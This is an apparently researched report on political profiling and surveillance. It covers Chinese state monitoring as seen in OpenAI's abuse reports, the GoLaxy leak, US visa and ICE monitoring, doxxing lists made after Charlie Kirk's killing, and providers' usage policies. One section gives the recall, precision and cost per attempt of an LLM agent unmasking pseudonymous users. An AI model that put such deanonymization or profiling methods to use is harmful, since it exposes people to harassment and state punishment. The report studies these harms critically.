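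Nearly all the AI tools that campaigns name are hosted. In the AAPC survey, 74% of consultants used ChatGPT, 51% Google's Gemini and 42% Anthropic's Claude. No open-weight model was on the list, although the 9% who used a tool custom-built for politics may have used one without naming it. NGP VAN, the main data platform for Democratic campaigns, builds its AI features on Anthropic's models, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A*. It runs them through an Amazon service that keeps the data from being used for training, so campaigns can get this protection without running a model themselves.

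Campaigns might still want open-weight models to avoid a provider's rules. In 2024 OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to the Social Science Research Council. Kennedy's chatbot returned after switching to another provider, so the suspension was only a temporary obstacle even for a campaign that depended on hosted models.

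There is no public evidence that a 2026 campaign used a language model, open-weight or hosted, to infer identified voters' party from their posts. American campaigns had little reason to try, because they could buy the same information with a phone number attached. Any that did try had little reason to disclose it. Texting vendors told Javaid that their clients avoid publicity, and in Anchor Change's survey, only 12% of the professionals who used AI for material that voters see always disclosed it. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.

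## States: monitoring and punishing opinion

A government that wants to find its critics has powers that no campaign has. It can order a platform to name an account's owner, make foreign visitors list their accounts, or arrest someone and search their phone. Governments did all of this before language models existed. Several now also want to use models to read political posts, but outsiders can rarely see what the models do with those posts.

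### Monitoring as a business in China

Online anger that gets out of hand can damage a Chinese official's career. In 2016 the central government made official bodies at every level responsible for responding to it promptly. Police, courts, hospitals and universities now routinely buy software to detect it. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a crowded market of vendors, many tied to state media. Even small cities with little international exposure increasingly want their vendors to cover Western platforms, since a scandal can start abroad.

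Much of this software tracks topics. A hospital alerted to spreading complaints, for example, doesn't need to know the patients' politics. Political profiling adds the step of labelling each author's politics, which a language model can do cheaply once a vendor has the posts.

Vendors are building DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, into their products or basing their own models on it. People still do much of the work, and Ohlberg finds that systems for writing and posting comments without a human operator seem to be mostly in testing.

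A small vendor gains a lot from a capable model that it can download for free and adapt. The secrecy of running a model locally probably matters less to the Chinese state when the alternative is a Chinese hosted service, because the state has power over the company that runs it. An American provider, by contrast, may ban the user and publish what it saw.

### What users told ChatGPT

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. These reports contain much of the public evidence that people in China use open-weight models to monitor social media, because some of those people also asked ChatGPT for help with their code and paperwork.

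OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes the earliest of these cases. A group of users, probably in China, wanted sales material for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They said it would read posts from X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms, pick out conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls for human rights demonstrations, and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. One account used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to this tool. The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, the one Lee and colleagues tested. The code ran it through Ollama, a program for using models on one's own machines.

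OpenAI saw the code and the sales pitches but could not tell whether anyone had deployed the tool. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify those claims, and a seller has a reason to exaggerate.

The task they described is also easier than inferring someone's party from posts about cooking or football. Someone who calls for a demonstration outside an embassy has stated a political view, and a keyword search would find many such posts. So Llama's weak scores on non-political posts do not mean the tool would have failed.

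OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes another user who wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social-media "probe". The user said the probe would scan six Western platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, and that the client was a government. OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used it. The user did not run the monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not name the model behind the probe, so the probe could have used an open-weight model, a hosted one or none at all.

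A second user in the same report, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a warning system. It would compare transport bookings with police records to flag travel by "high-risk" people with some connection to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The system would not need social-media posts or a model to interpret them.

OpenAI's most detailed case, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), draws on status reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish. The reports concerned "cyber special operations", the user's name for covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. The user said the teams running them relied on AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, write posts and produce internal documents, mostly with open-weight models on their own machines. According to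 one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8.

This is the closest public evidence to a state using open-weight models for political profiling, but OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used them. The user described AI as a regular part of the work but mentioned DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 only as models that teams had experimented with. OpenAI does not describe what a profile contained. The targets it names include the dissident Li Ying, who posts as "Teacher Li", and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, whose views can be inferred without a model because both openly criticise the Chinese government.

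OpenAI found better evidence for some of the harassment the user described. The user mentioned a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such posts in 2023. The user also described a website with sensitive personal information on more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI matched it to a site it had exposed in 2024.

Claims about offline punishment are harder to check. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another prompt, the user described how officers might falsely accuse a suspect to an employer or landlord. Abroad, operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

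In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and it refused. At the end of the month, they asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags on X, Pixiv and other sites, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead.

The campaign evidently went ahead even though one hosted model refused to help. A downloaded model may have replaced ChatGPT, but people could also have written the plan themselves. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on such campaigns in one province alone.

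The Takaichi campaign reached very few people, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. In a separate update, the user recorded that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. But harassment does not need a large audience, and the user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI takes those claims seriously because intimidation accompanied the posts.

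OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes a later case that suggests continued demand for such systems. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of the Chinese police asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it. The users named no open-weight model, and OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

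All these cases were discovered because the users did some of their work with a hosted model. As open-weight models become better at programming, fewer such users will need ChatGPT, so reports like these may reveal less even if the monitoring grows.

### The GoLaxy documents

Internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing vendor that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, provide evidence that does not depend on what users typed into ChatGPT. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to the papers in April 2025. The source was apparently an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions. In September the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages, which Goldstein and Benson published in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

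According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), GoLaxy claimed in one document to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It also collected information on more than 2,000 other American public figures and on 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The documents do not show how detailed the politicians' profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them.

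Accounts of the 117 lawmakers differ on their party and on whether all were in office. The Record calls them Republicans, while the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security gives the same number without a party. The likely reason, according to the Times, is that every representative named in the documents was a Republican, but GoLaxy probably collected information on Democrats too, so the named examples do not establish that all 117 were Republicans. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) calls them "sitting" lawmakers, whereas the Times calls them "current and former".

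The figure of 117 may also be a misunderstanding. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises Doublethink Lab's later reading of the leaked papers. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, describes a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. Someone could have mistaken the Congress's number for a number of people, though GoLaxy may also have had a separate list of 117.

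Much of GoLaxy's material on Taiwan required no inference. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that GoLaxy's database listed Taiwanese politicians' party affiliations, which are public, along with their jobs, homes, education and religion. The wider collection included about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. These records could help someone match a named account to a person, which is often harder than labelling the account.

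Another project was closer to political profiling. GoLaxy planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and use them, rather than people's own posts, to sort the people mentioned into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective", with at least 1,000 key people in each group. The Online Citizen describes this as a plan, so its report doesn't show that GoLaxy finished the lists.

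The largest claim about social-media users concerns Hong Kong. GoLaxy said that, around the time of the 2020 national security law, it had filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. When a group makes up only about one in sixty accounts, a classifier can easily flag more outsiders than members. The published accounts give no error rate, and GoLaxy appears to have made the claim in a pitch to senior figures at the Academy.

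Several articles connect GoLaxy's operations with DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that the company created fake personas with tools including DeepSeek's "open-source reasoning model", and allegedly used the personas against opposition to the Hong Kong law and before Taiwan's January 2024 election. DeepSeek released R1 a year after that election, so R1 cannot have been used in either operation. Most of the dated GoLaxy papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, also before R1's release.

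The Times gives a more precise account, citing GoLaxy's website, which said that the company's public-facing platform had begun using DeepSeek. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so GoLaxy could have used them without downloading the weights. There is some evidence that GoLaxy later adopted an open-weight model, but none that this model produced the profiles in the leaked papers.

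GoLaxy told the Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise", that it had built no bot network and done no work related to Hong Kong or to elections, and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. Its claim of independence is hard to accept because The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists Communist Party internet offices in Qinghai and Tibet among its customers, and former US officials told the Times that American agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. When the Times asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing references to national-security work from its website.

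The company's claims about its abilities deserve more doubt, since many of them come from material meant to impress clients. An analyst quoted by Defense One said it was unclear whether AI increases the impact of influence operations. The Hong Kong claim, if true, is also evidence that a state-backed company could sort a large population by political activity before modern open-weight models were available.

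### American agencies and political posts

In March 2021 the US Postal Service's Internet Covert Operations Program monitored discussion of protests against lockdowns and 5G networks on Parler and Telegram. The accounts it monitored leaned to the right, according to *Stop the Chill* (2026), an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict such monitoring. Yahoo News, which revealed the programme, reported that its tools included Clearview AI's facial recognition and keyword searches by the analytics company Zignal Labs. In 2022 the Postal Service's inspector general found that some of the searches had exceeded the postal inspectors' legal authority because their terms had no connection to the mail.

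The inspectors were following discussions of planned protests, and the public reports do not describe them labeling each user with a party. But a search for posts against lockdowns mostly finds people on one side of a political argument, so it can produce a list of opponents without a classifier.

The United States sharply expanded its monitoring of foreigners' social media in 2025. In March the State Department began using AI to search student visa holders' posts for apparent support for Hamas, in a programme that Axios reported under the name "Catch and Revoke". In June it told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social-media profiles public and instructed consular officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government or founding principles. In August the immigration service announced that it would count "anti-American" views against applicants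 for some immigration benefits. In December the State Department told skilled workers seeking H-1B visas to make their profiles public too.

These visa rules remove two of the main obstacles a private profiler faces. Since 2019, most visa applicants have had to list the usernames they used in the previous five years, so officials do not have to work out who owns an account. If the profile is also public, they don't have to buy the posts from a data vendor. Applicants who refuse risk being denied a visa.

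US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has bought monitoring tools for domestic use. In 2025 it sought contractors who would use AI to classify social-media posts as positive, neutral or negative. It also gave Penlink a contract without competitive bidding. A letter published by the Colorado Attorney General (2026) describes two Penlink products: Webloc, which tracks devices within an area on a map, and Tangles, which compiles details of a person's daily life. The two draw on data from brokers and social-media accounts. The Lever, a news site, reported that ICE had also bought a $5.7 million licence for Zignal Labs' monitoring software.

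A negative post about ICE may express a political opinion, but it could also come from someone whose relative has been arrested or whose paperwork is late. Sentiment is therefore a poor substitute for a political label. Officials could still do harm with it if they treated every hostile post as a reason to investigate its author.

| Programme or tool | Agency | Reported use | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
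| Covert Operations Program, 2021 | Postal Service | Searching public posts about protests | None reported |
| "Catch and Revoke", 2025 | State Department | Reviewing visa holders' posts | Undisclosed |
| Tangles, 2025 | ICE | Assembling information about individuals | Undisclosed |
| Zignal Labs, 2025 | ICE | Monitoring posts | Undisclosed |

The postal programme is not evidence against open-weight language models, because the searches described above took place almost two years before Meta released the first Llama. Neither the agencies nor the vendors appear to have disclosed which language models, if any, the newer tools use. Tangles and Zignal's software are proprietary, but they could still include open-weight models, since a vendor can run one inside software that its customers cannot inspect.

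### What American courts have decided

The fullest account of how officials used political speech against foreigners comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by two academic associations. In September 2025 Judge William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by singling out foreign students and academics for arrest and deportation because of their pro-Palestinian views. In January 2026 he ordered a remedy for certain members of the associations, under which courts would presume that any change for the worse in their immigration status was retaliation for their speech.

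Peter Hatch, a senior ICE official, testified at the trial that analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a private website that identifies pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 of these people. One of the best-known targets was Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, whom ICE held for about six weeks in 2025. She had co-written an article in a student newspaper under her own name.

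In these cases the government punished people for opinions they had stated, and in many cases a private group had already identified those people. A language model might have helped officials go through the names faster, but the trial did not establish that officials relied on a model's label to decide whom to arrest. The case is therefore strong evidence that a democratic government will punish opinion, but it provides little evidence about profiling technology.

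The ruling concerned arrests and deportations, and did not decide whether the government may use AI to read people's posts. Three trade unions raised that question in October 2025, when they sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in New York. They argue that the monitoring discriminates by viewpoint and has frightened their members into silence. In a survey the unions cited, more than 60% of United Auto Workers respondents who knew about the monitoring said they had changed their behaviour on social media. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, so the figure cannot be applied to all members.

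Two documentary-film organisations sued in 2019 over the rule that visa applicants must list their social-media accounts, arguing that it deterred foreign filmmakers from speaking freely. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, and the organisations appealed. Courts generally give the government wide discretion over who may enter the country, so applicants abroad have weaker protection than students already living there.

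### How much surveillance silences people

Many people who change what they post will never be arrested or even investigated. Researchers have tried to measure this self-censorship, known as a chilling effect, mainly by studying what happened after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the extent of its internet surveillance in June 2013.

Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the June 2013 revelations of NSA surveillance, then fell to about 2.2 million within two months. They stayed lower through the end of the study in August 2014. The timing fits a chilling effect, but the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, which would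 exaggerate the fall.

A smaller effect appeared in Google searches. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 search terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government, then compared changes in traffic for the more and less sensitive terms. Searches for the most sensitive terms fell by around 5%. Comparing the two groups is more convincing than a before-and-after count because it accounts for changes that affected all searches.

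Neither study measured political posts. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) came closer in *Under Surveillance*, an experiment with 255 American internet users. Some of them read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and said how willing they would be to comment on, share or like it. The reminder made some people less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them, particularly if they considered surveillance justified. Because the effect depended on these beliefs, there is no single percentage by which surveillance reduced speech. The study also measured only what people said they would do.

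Writers reported larger changes in a 2013 survey by PEN America, an organisation that defends free expression. Of about 520 respondents, 28% said they had curtailed or avoided social media because of surveillance, and 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular subject. The respondents were PEN members with a strong interest in free speech, and they described their own motives, so the survey probably overstates the effect on the general public.

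Punishing critics publicly does not always silence others. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017 to study the effects of Saudi Arabia imprisoning well-known critics. The prisoners criticised the government less after their release, but their followers criticised it more, including by calling for regime change. Other prominent Saudis continued to speak out.

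These results may not carry over to a state that quietly labels ordinary users. The arrest of a famous critic attracts attention and sympathy, while someone who loses a visa or a job over an inferred opinion may never learn the reason. None of these studies tested how people react when they know software can infer their politics from posts about other subjects. They might stop posting, or carry on as before because they cannot tell which posts are risky.

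## Harassers and private lists of opponents

Private individuals and groups can harass someone by publishing their name, opinion and workplace, then waiting for an employer, an official or a crowd of strangers to act. This takes hardly any money and, unlike arresting someone or refusing a visa, no legal authority. States also use this tactic against dissidents.

### The lists made after Charlie Kirk's killing

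Turning Point USA, a conservative campus organisation, launched its Professor Watchlist in November 2016. The list named nearly 200 academics whom the group accused of discriminating against conservative students and spreading "leftist propaganda". Whitford (2026), in *Professor Watchlist Goes Dark, but Its Legacy Lives On*, reports that the list had grown to more than 1,100 professors and institutions by early 2026, shortly before the site went offline without explanation.

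The killing of Turning Point co-founder Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025 set off a much faster campaign. Within hours, the website Expose Charlie's Murderers was collecting details of people who had supposedly celebrated his death. It asked the public to submit each person's full name, employer and location, along with screenshots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Website ‘Charlie’s Murderers’ exposes Kirk’s posthumous critics*.

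Two days after the killing, NPR (2025) found just over 40 people on the site, although the organisers claimed more than 20,000 entries. The project then reappeared as the Charlie Kirk Data Foundation, which claimed 63,648 entries in its last update, on 14 September (Salon, 2025). The organisers were asking for donations at the time and raised more than $30,000 in cryptocurrency before the project disappeared, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA site took money to unmask Charlie Kirk critics*. Nobody outside the project has confirmed the 20,000 or 63,648 figures.

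Popular social-media accounts did more of the documented damage. Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025) found that one of them, Libs of TikTok, shared the names and profiles of at least 134 people in the first week. The activist Scott Presler shared posts about 70 people. Typically, an account posted a screenshot with the employer's name and phone number, and hundreds of angry or threatening messages followed. *She posted about Charlie Kirk’s death. Within eight hours, she was fired* (Huo, 2025) describes a woman who saw her own Facebook post on an X account with over 500,000 followers and knew at once that she would lose her job.

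Politicians added to the pressure. Vice President JD Vance told listeners to "call their employer", and the State Department revoked the visas of six foreigners. Joshua Bregy, a climate scientist at Clemson University in South Carolina, shared a post saying that no one should be gunned down, but that Kirk should not become a martyr. Clemson first promised to protect free speech, but fired Bregy four days later, after state lawmakers threatened its funding.

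Reuters counted more than 600 people whose employers fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined them over comments about the killing. More than 350 of them worked in education. Some had welcomed the killing or hoped for more, but at least a dozen had condemned it. The total is probably higher, because many employers did not disclose what they had done.

Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026) reported that some of these people had received settlements totaling at least $2 million by late May. Many of the payouts reached six figures, but the recipients were still dealing with the effects of losing their jobs, according to GBH's *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (2026). The 19 lawsuits that Reuters had found by November 2025 were against employers, so they would do little to deter the people who publish the names.

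### People named by mistake

Reuters found at least five people who were blamed for someone else's comments. Cindy Rehberg, an associate principal at a Wisconsin primary school, was probably one of them. Ryan Fournier, a conservative activist, attributed a post by a "Cynthia Irene" to her, although Irene is neither her middle name nor her maiden name. The school district had received 560 voicemails by the next morning, according to FOX6 News' *Charlie Kirk death, Elkhorn schools dealing with misinformation*, and more than 800 over the weekend, according to NBC26's *Elkhorn associate principal speaks out after false Charlie Kirk post spreads online*. Fournier corrected the claim on Sunday night, two days after making it, and asked for more detailed tips in future.

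Ali Nasrati, who worked in IT at a Walmart in Virginia, says he has never posted about politics. *A Muslim Walmart worker says he was impersonated* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that an X account using his name and photographs had celebrated Kirk's killer. Another account shared those posts with its 180,000 followers and named his workplace. Walmart suspended him with pay, strangers texted him his home address with the words "we're on our way", and his family left their home. X told him that the second account had broken no rules. X's ban on publishing private information exempts details that are already public, such as a workplace on a LinkedIn profile.

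A group of maths teachers in Arizona, who had not posted about Kirk either, wore white T-shirts with fake blood and the words "problem solved" as Halloween costumes. A Turning Point employee falsely accused them of mocking Kirk's killing, and they received death threats, according to KJZZ's *Arizona teachers' costumes weren't about Charlie Kirk. They're facing death threats anyway* (2025).

People made all these mistakes without a classifier. They matched a similar first name, trusted a fake account or misread a photograph, and the crowd did not wait for anyone to check. A more accurate classifier would not have protected Nasrati, because the posts did celebrate the killing and the mistake was about who had written them.

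### Canary Mission and the government's list

Canary Mission, an anonymously run pro-Israel website, lists students and academics whom it accuses of hatred towards the United States, Israel or Jews. In *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025), Judge Young used Peter Hatch's testimony to describe how the site became the main source of names for ICE's investigation of pro-Palestinian protesters.

Hatch had never heard of the site before March 2025, when his superiors told him to go through its whole list. The job was too big for his usual staff, so he borrowed analysts from the counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cybercrime units. They would normally have written a report on everyone they reviewed, but the list was so long that they reported only on people involved in protests.

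Some of those reports also included Canary Mission's claims. The file on Rümeysa Öztürk contained her profile from the site and her newspaper article, according to The Tufts Daily's *ICE official confirms use of Canary Mission in Rümeysa Öztürk's arrest* (2025). The released files on five students repeated "unvetted and unsupported allegations" from groups like Canary Mission, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech*. The institute represented the academics who sued, so it is not neutral on the allegations, and the court made no finding on whether the site's profiles were true. But Hatch's testimony is strong evidence that an anonymous private group largely determined whom the government looked at.

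Hatch's team also took names from the website of Betar, a right-wing Jewish group. Betar's spokesman said the group had used a facial-recognition tool called NesherAI to identify some of the people on its own deportation list, according to ABC News' *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation*. The tool's developer, Eliyahu Hawila, also used it to identify a woman who had covered everything but her eyes at a New York rally. Pro-Israel groups that circulated her photograph and employer's name said she soon lost her job, and the company confirmed she no longer worked there.

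### What people did by hand

Reports on these lists mention only one AI tool, NesherAI, which matches faces, not text. No public evidence shows that anyone used a language model, open-weight or hosted, to compile the Kirk lists, Professor Watchlist or Canary Mission's database. A volunteer could have used one privately without leaving any trace, but the Kirk campaign had little need for one because its targets had mentioned Kirk in the week of his death, often under their own names, and other people sent in the screenshots.

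The organisers ran short of time to read the submissions. One of Presler's requests drew more than 2,700 replies in a day, and he told his followers, "Can't keep up with all of you". A language model could have read those replies for well under a dollar at the prices given earlier. This could have made the lists longer, but whether more people would have lost their jobs also depends on how many names a crowd can pay attention to.

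### Matching pseudonymous accounts to people

Someone who criticised Kirk under a pseudonym was much safer, because nobody knew which employer to call. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection a pseudonym still gives, without trying to infer anyone's politics.

The researchers mostly used people who had not hidden their identity, so that they could check the answers. The main group was 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

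In other tests, models had to find the right match in a fixed pool of accounts. The table shows precision and recall, where recall is the share of the people the system was looking for that it correctly found.

| Test | People sought | Candidate pool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real names | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit to real names | 25 | Open web | 52% | 72% |
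| Reddit users discussing careers to real names | 36 | Open web | 25% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method without language models, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities, found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users' accounts at the same precision. The result for film forums was much weaker because the models were given only what people had written about films, and about half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of those users but 48% of users who had mentioned ten or more.

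Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn page probably also reveal more in their posts than someone who is trying to hide. A smaller test, closer to real conditions, used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent named 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge those matches themselves, so the count is less certain than the others.

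The 99% precision is also harder to reach in practice, because everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. Suppose only 100 people in a group of 10,000 have one. At the same recall, the system would find 45 of them. If it wrongly matched the other 9,900 people at the test's error rate, it would also produce about 45 false matches, and its precision would be about 50%.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that a system can avoid this problem by answering only when its confidence is very high. On the split Reddit histories, they calculate that it could find 9% of users at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But that result would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people, too few to show that errors are that rare.

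The language models named in the study are all hosted: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. The researchers do not say which model searched the web. The best open-weight models have probably caught up with these since, but nobody appears to have published the same test on one.

### Why a name matters more to a harasser

Naming the people who wrote 1,000 hostile pseudonymous posts would cost a harasser $1,000 to $4,000 at the study's prices. A LinkedIn match also reveals a person's employer, which the Kirk website had to get from its visitors. An American campaign can ignore pseudonymous accounts because it already has the voter file. Naming the owners of a million accounts would cost it $1 million to $4 million, mostly to find people it could already reach.

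A harasser may also start from a known person, such as a teacher, and look for that person's pseudonymous account. People often write more freely under a pseudonym, so the account may contain political opinions the person has kept from colleagues. The harasser then needs a way to link the account to the person more than a political classifier, since the opinions may be obvious to anyone who reads the posts.

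Mistakes also do more harm here than in a campaign's mailing. If 1,000 accounts were as easy to identify as those in the Hacker News test, the agent would name the right owner for about 670 and the wrong person for 74. A harasser who published those 74 names could expose the people to threats like those Rehberg and Nasrati received. They might also find it harder to clear themselves, because a model that searches by job, city and interests will tend to pick someone who resembles the real author.

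The results for film forums and career discussions suggest that people who reveal little about themselves remain difficult to identify. Harassers also need something that will make strangers angry, such as a screenshot of someone mocking a murder. A model's guess that someone votes Democratic, based on posts about cars and music, probably would not make them angry. Inferred politics would be more useful for choosing whose old posts to search for something that would.

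## Refusals, licences and other technical barriers

The provider of a hosted model can write rules against political profiling, train the model to refuse, search its logs for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can only write rules and train refusals, and both depend on the user's cooperation.

### What the providers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain the clearest ban. They prohibit "classification of individuals based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. OpenAI doesn't list these attributes, but they presumably include political views. Taken literally, the ban would also cover Lee and colleagues' experiment and the labelling that Cerina and Duch did for their polls. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and customers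 need its approval for any police, intelligence or national-security use.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions political opinions only in a ban on inferring them from biometric data, such as photographs of faces, but several broader clauses would cover much political profiling. Customers may not track people's online activities without consent, even by analysing data they already hold. They also may not unmask pseudonymous writers or compile dossiers to harass or monitor someone. A police force can't use Claude to list a government's critics, but a pollster can count each party's supporters, because the policy permits aggregated or anonymised analysis. It is less clear whether a market-research company could label a million accounts by party. In December 2025, Anthropic's stricter guidance for agents (programs that let a model carry out a series of steps on its own) barred customers from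 using them to build profiles based on "sensitive characteristics".

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on campaigning now differ more than they did. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) relaxed a general ban on campaign material but kept a ban on "voter and campaign targeting". Its current policy has no such clause. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates that policy to 12 November 2026. OpenAI still forbids targeting. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to use OpenAI's models to analyse data but not to decide which voter should receive which message.

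Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans monitoring people without their consent and "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent", with possible exceptions for science and other purposes, but it does not mention inferring politics. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 does restrict inference. Users may not "infer health, demographic, or other sensitive personal or private information" without the rights and consents that the law requires. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has a similar rule. Because Meta's rule depends on the law, it adds little where anyone may legally infer a stranger's politics from public posts.

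### Licences for downloaded models

A downloaded model's licence sets the rules for using it, and many popular models now have licences that do not restrict what people use the models for.

| Model | Licence | Limits on political profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Llama 4 | Meta's own | Only where the law requires rights or consent |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own | Users must follow a separate list of prohibited uses |
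| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | None |
| Many Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | None |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source software licences that let people use, change and pass on a model for any purpose, as long as they keep the legal notices. Chinese developers adopted them early, and American companies have followed. Google's earlier open-weight models were covered by its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which prohibited certain uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 and presented the change as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". Meta did the same in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

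Anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google's API must follow the company's list of prohibited uses, unlike someone who downloads the weights, according to a reply in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

A restrictive licence does little against someone who profiles people in secret, because the developer never learns of the breach. It might deter a company that openly sells a profiling product built on Llama, since Meta could sue. But that company could switch to a Qwen model, which has no such restriction.

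### What providers detect

Providers of hosted models can check whether customers follow the rules. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to a help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. If Anthropic suspects customers of breaking its rules, it may warn them, slow their access or close their accounts.

AI companies sometimes catch and ban people who use their models for political profiling. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI described banning users who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One had asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another had asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. In both cases the models returned only public information. Both requests named a specific target, so their purpose was much easier to recognise than that of a request to sort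 a batch of posts.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much profiling goes undetected. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined in 2023 published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when taking action against them. Companies' reports on the accounts they ban don't show how many other customers did the same thing without being caught.

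### How often models refuse

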